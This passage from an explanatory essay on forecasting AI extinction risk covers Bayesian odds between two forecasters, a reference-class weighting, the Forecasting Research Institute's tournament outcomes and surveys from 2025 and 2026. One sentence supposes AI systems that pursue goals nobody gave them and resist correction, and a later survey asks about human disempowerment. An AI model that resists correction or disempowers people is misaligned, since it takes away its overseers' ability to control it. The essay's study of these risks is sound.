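Neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Anna's probability is nine times what it was, but the gap between them has hardly narrowed. Ben's odds started at 1,313 times Anna's, and that ratio will stay the same as long as they agree on how strong each piece of evidence is. Anna would need three independent findings of this strength to reach 91%, and slightly more evidence than that to reach Ben's starting probability.

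The gap in the 2023 study was smaller but still large. The odds implied by estimates of 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of about 200, so a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to one to reach the concerned group's estimate. People also disagree about what the evidence means. Some of the concerned participants said a positive finding by METR would reassure them, because it would mean someone had caught the danger in time.

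Anna and Ben don't have to choose a single class. If *w* is the weight someone gives to the successor species, and the rest goes to inventions, then

P(extinction) = *w* × 93% + (1 − *w*) × 1%

With a weight of 10%, the answer is about 10%. With a weight of 1%, it is about 2%, twice Anna's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the alarming class, even for someone who thinks that class probably doesn't apply. The 93% is a poor estimate because of the weaknesses in the dozen cases, but a more defensible figure of 30% would still account for most of the total at a weight of 10%.

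The choice of reference class is not entirely arbitrary, because whether AI is more like an invention or a rival species depends partly on things people can observe, such as whether systems pursue goals nobody gave them, resist correction and can do without human labour. Researchers can use tests of AI systems to help answer those questions, which they can't answer from the record of inventions.

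### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By late 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts from 2022. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

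| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four tests aren't independent, because they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models. Multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to one in favour of the experts, therefore overstates the evidence. The tests are still a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI.

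Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk. An accurate forecast about a mathematics benchmark therefore doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction.

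Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about improbable events that didn't happen. It has the same weakness as the security guard's method, because it would have missed the advance in AI despite scoring well overall.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The Institute now runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the great majority of its forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders know more about their unreleased systems, but they also have a commercial interest in impressing customers and investors. The experts disagree a great deal, and about half of the variation in their forecasts comes from differences between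 people. The other half comes from each person's own uncertainty.

By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, so at least on this point they have responded to the evidence.

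An earlier date for capable AI raises the chance of extinction by 2100 only if capable AI is dangerous, and the panel's answers about software tasks don't address that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* addresses the danger more directly. The institute asked the panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, though even a high estimate for such a catastrophe wouldn't be a forecast of extinction. It posed many of its questions separately for different speeds of AI progress, so readers can tell whether people disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it would do.

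Surveys that ask about a wider range of outcomes produce much higher estimates. In a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 60 self-selected respondents gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some respondents pointed out that disempowerment needn't be a catastrophe if AI systems kept human values.
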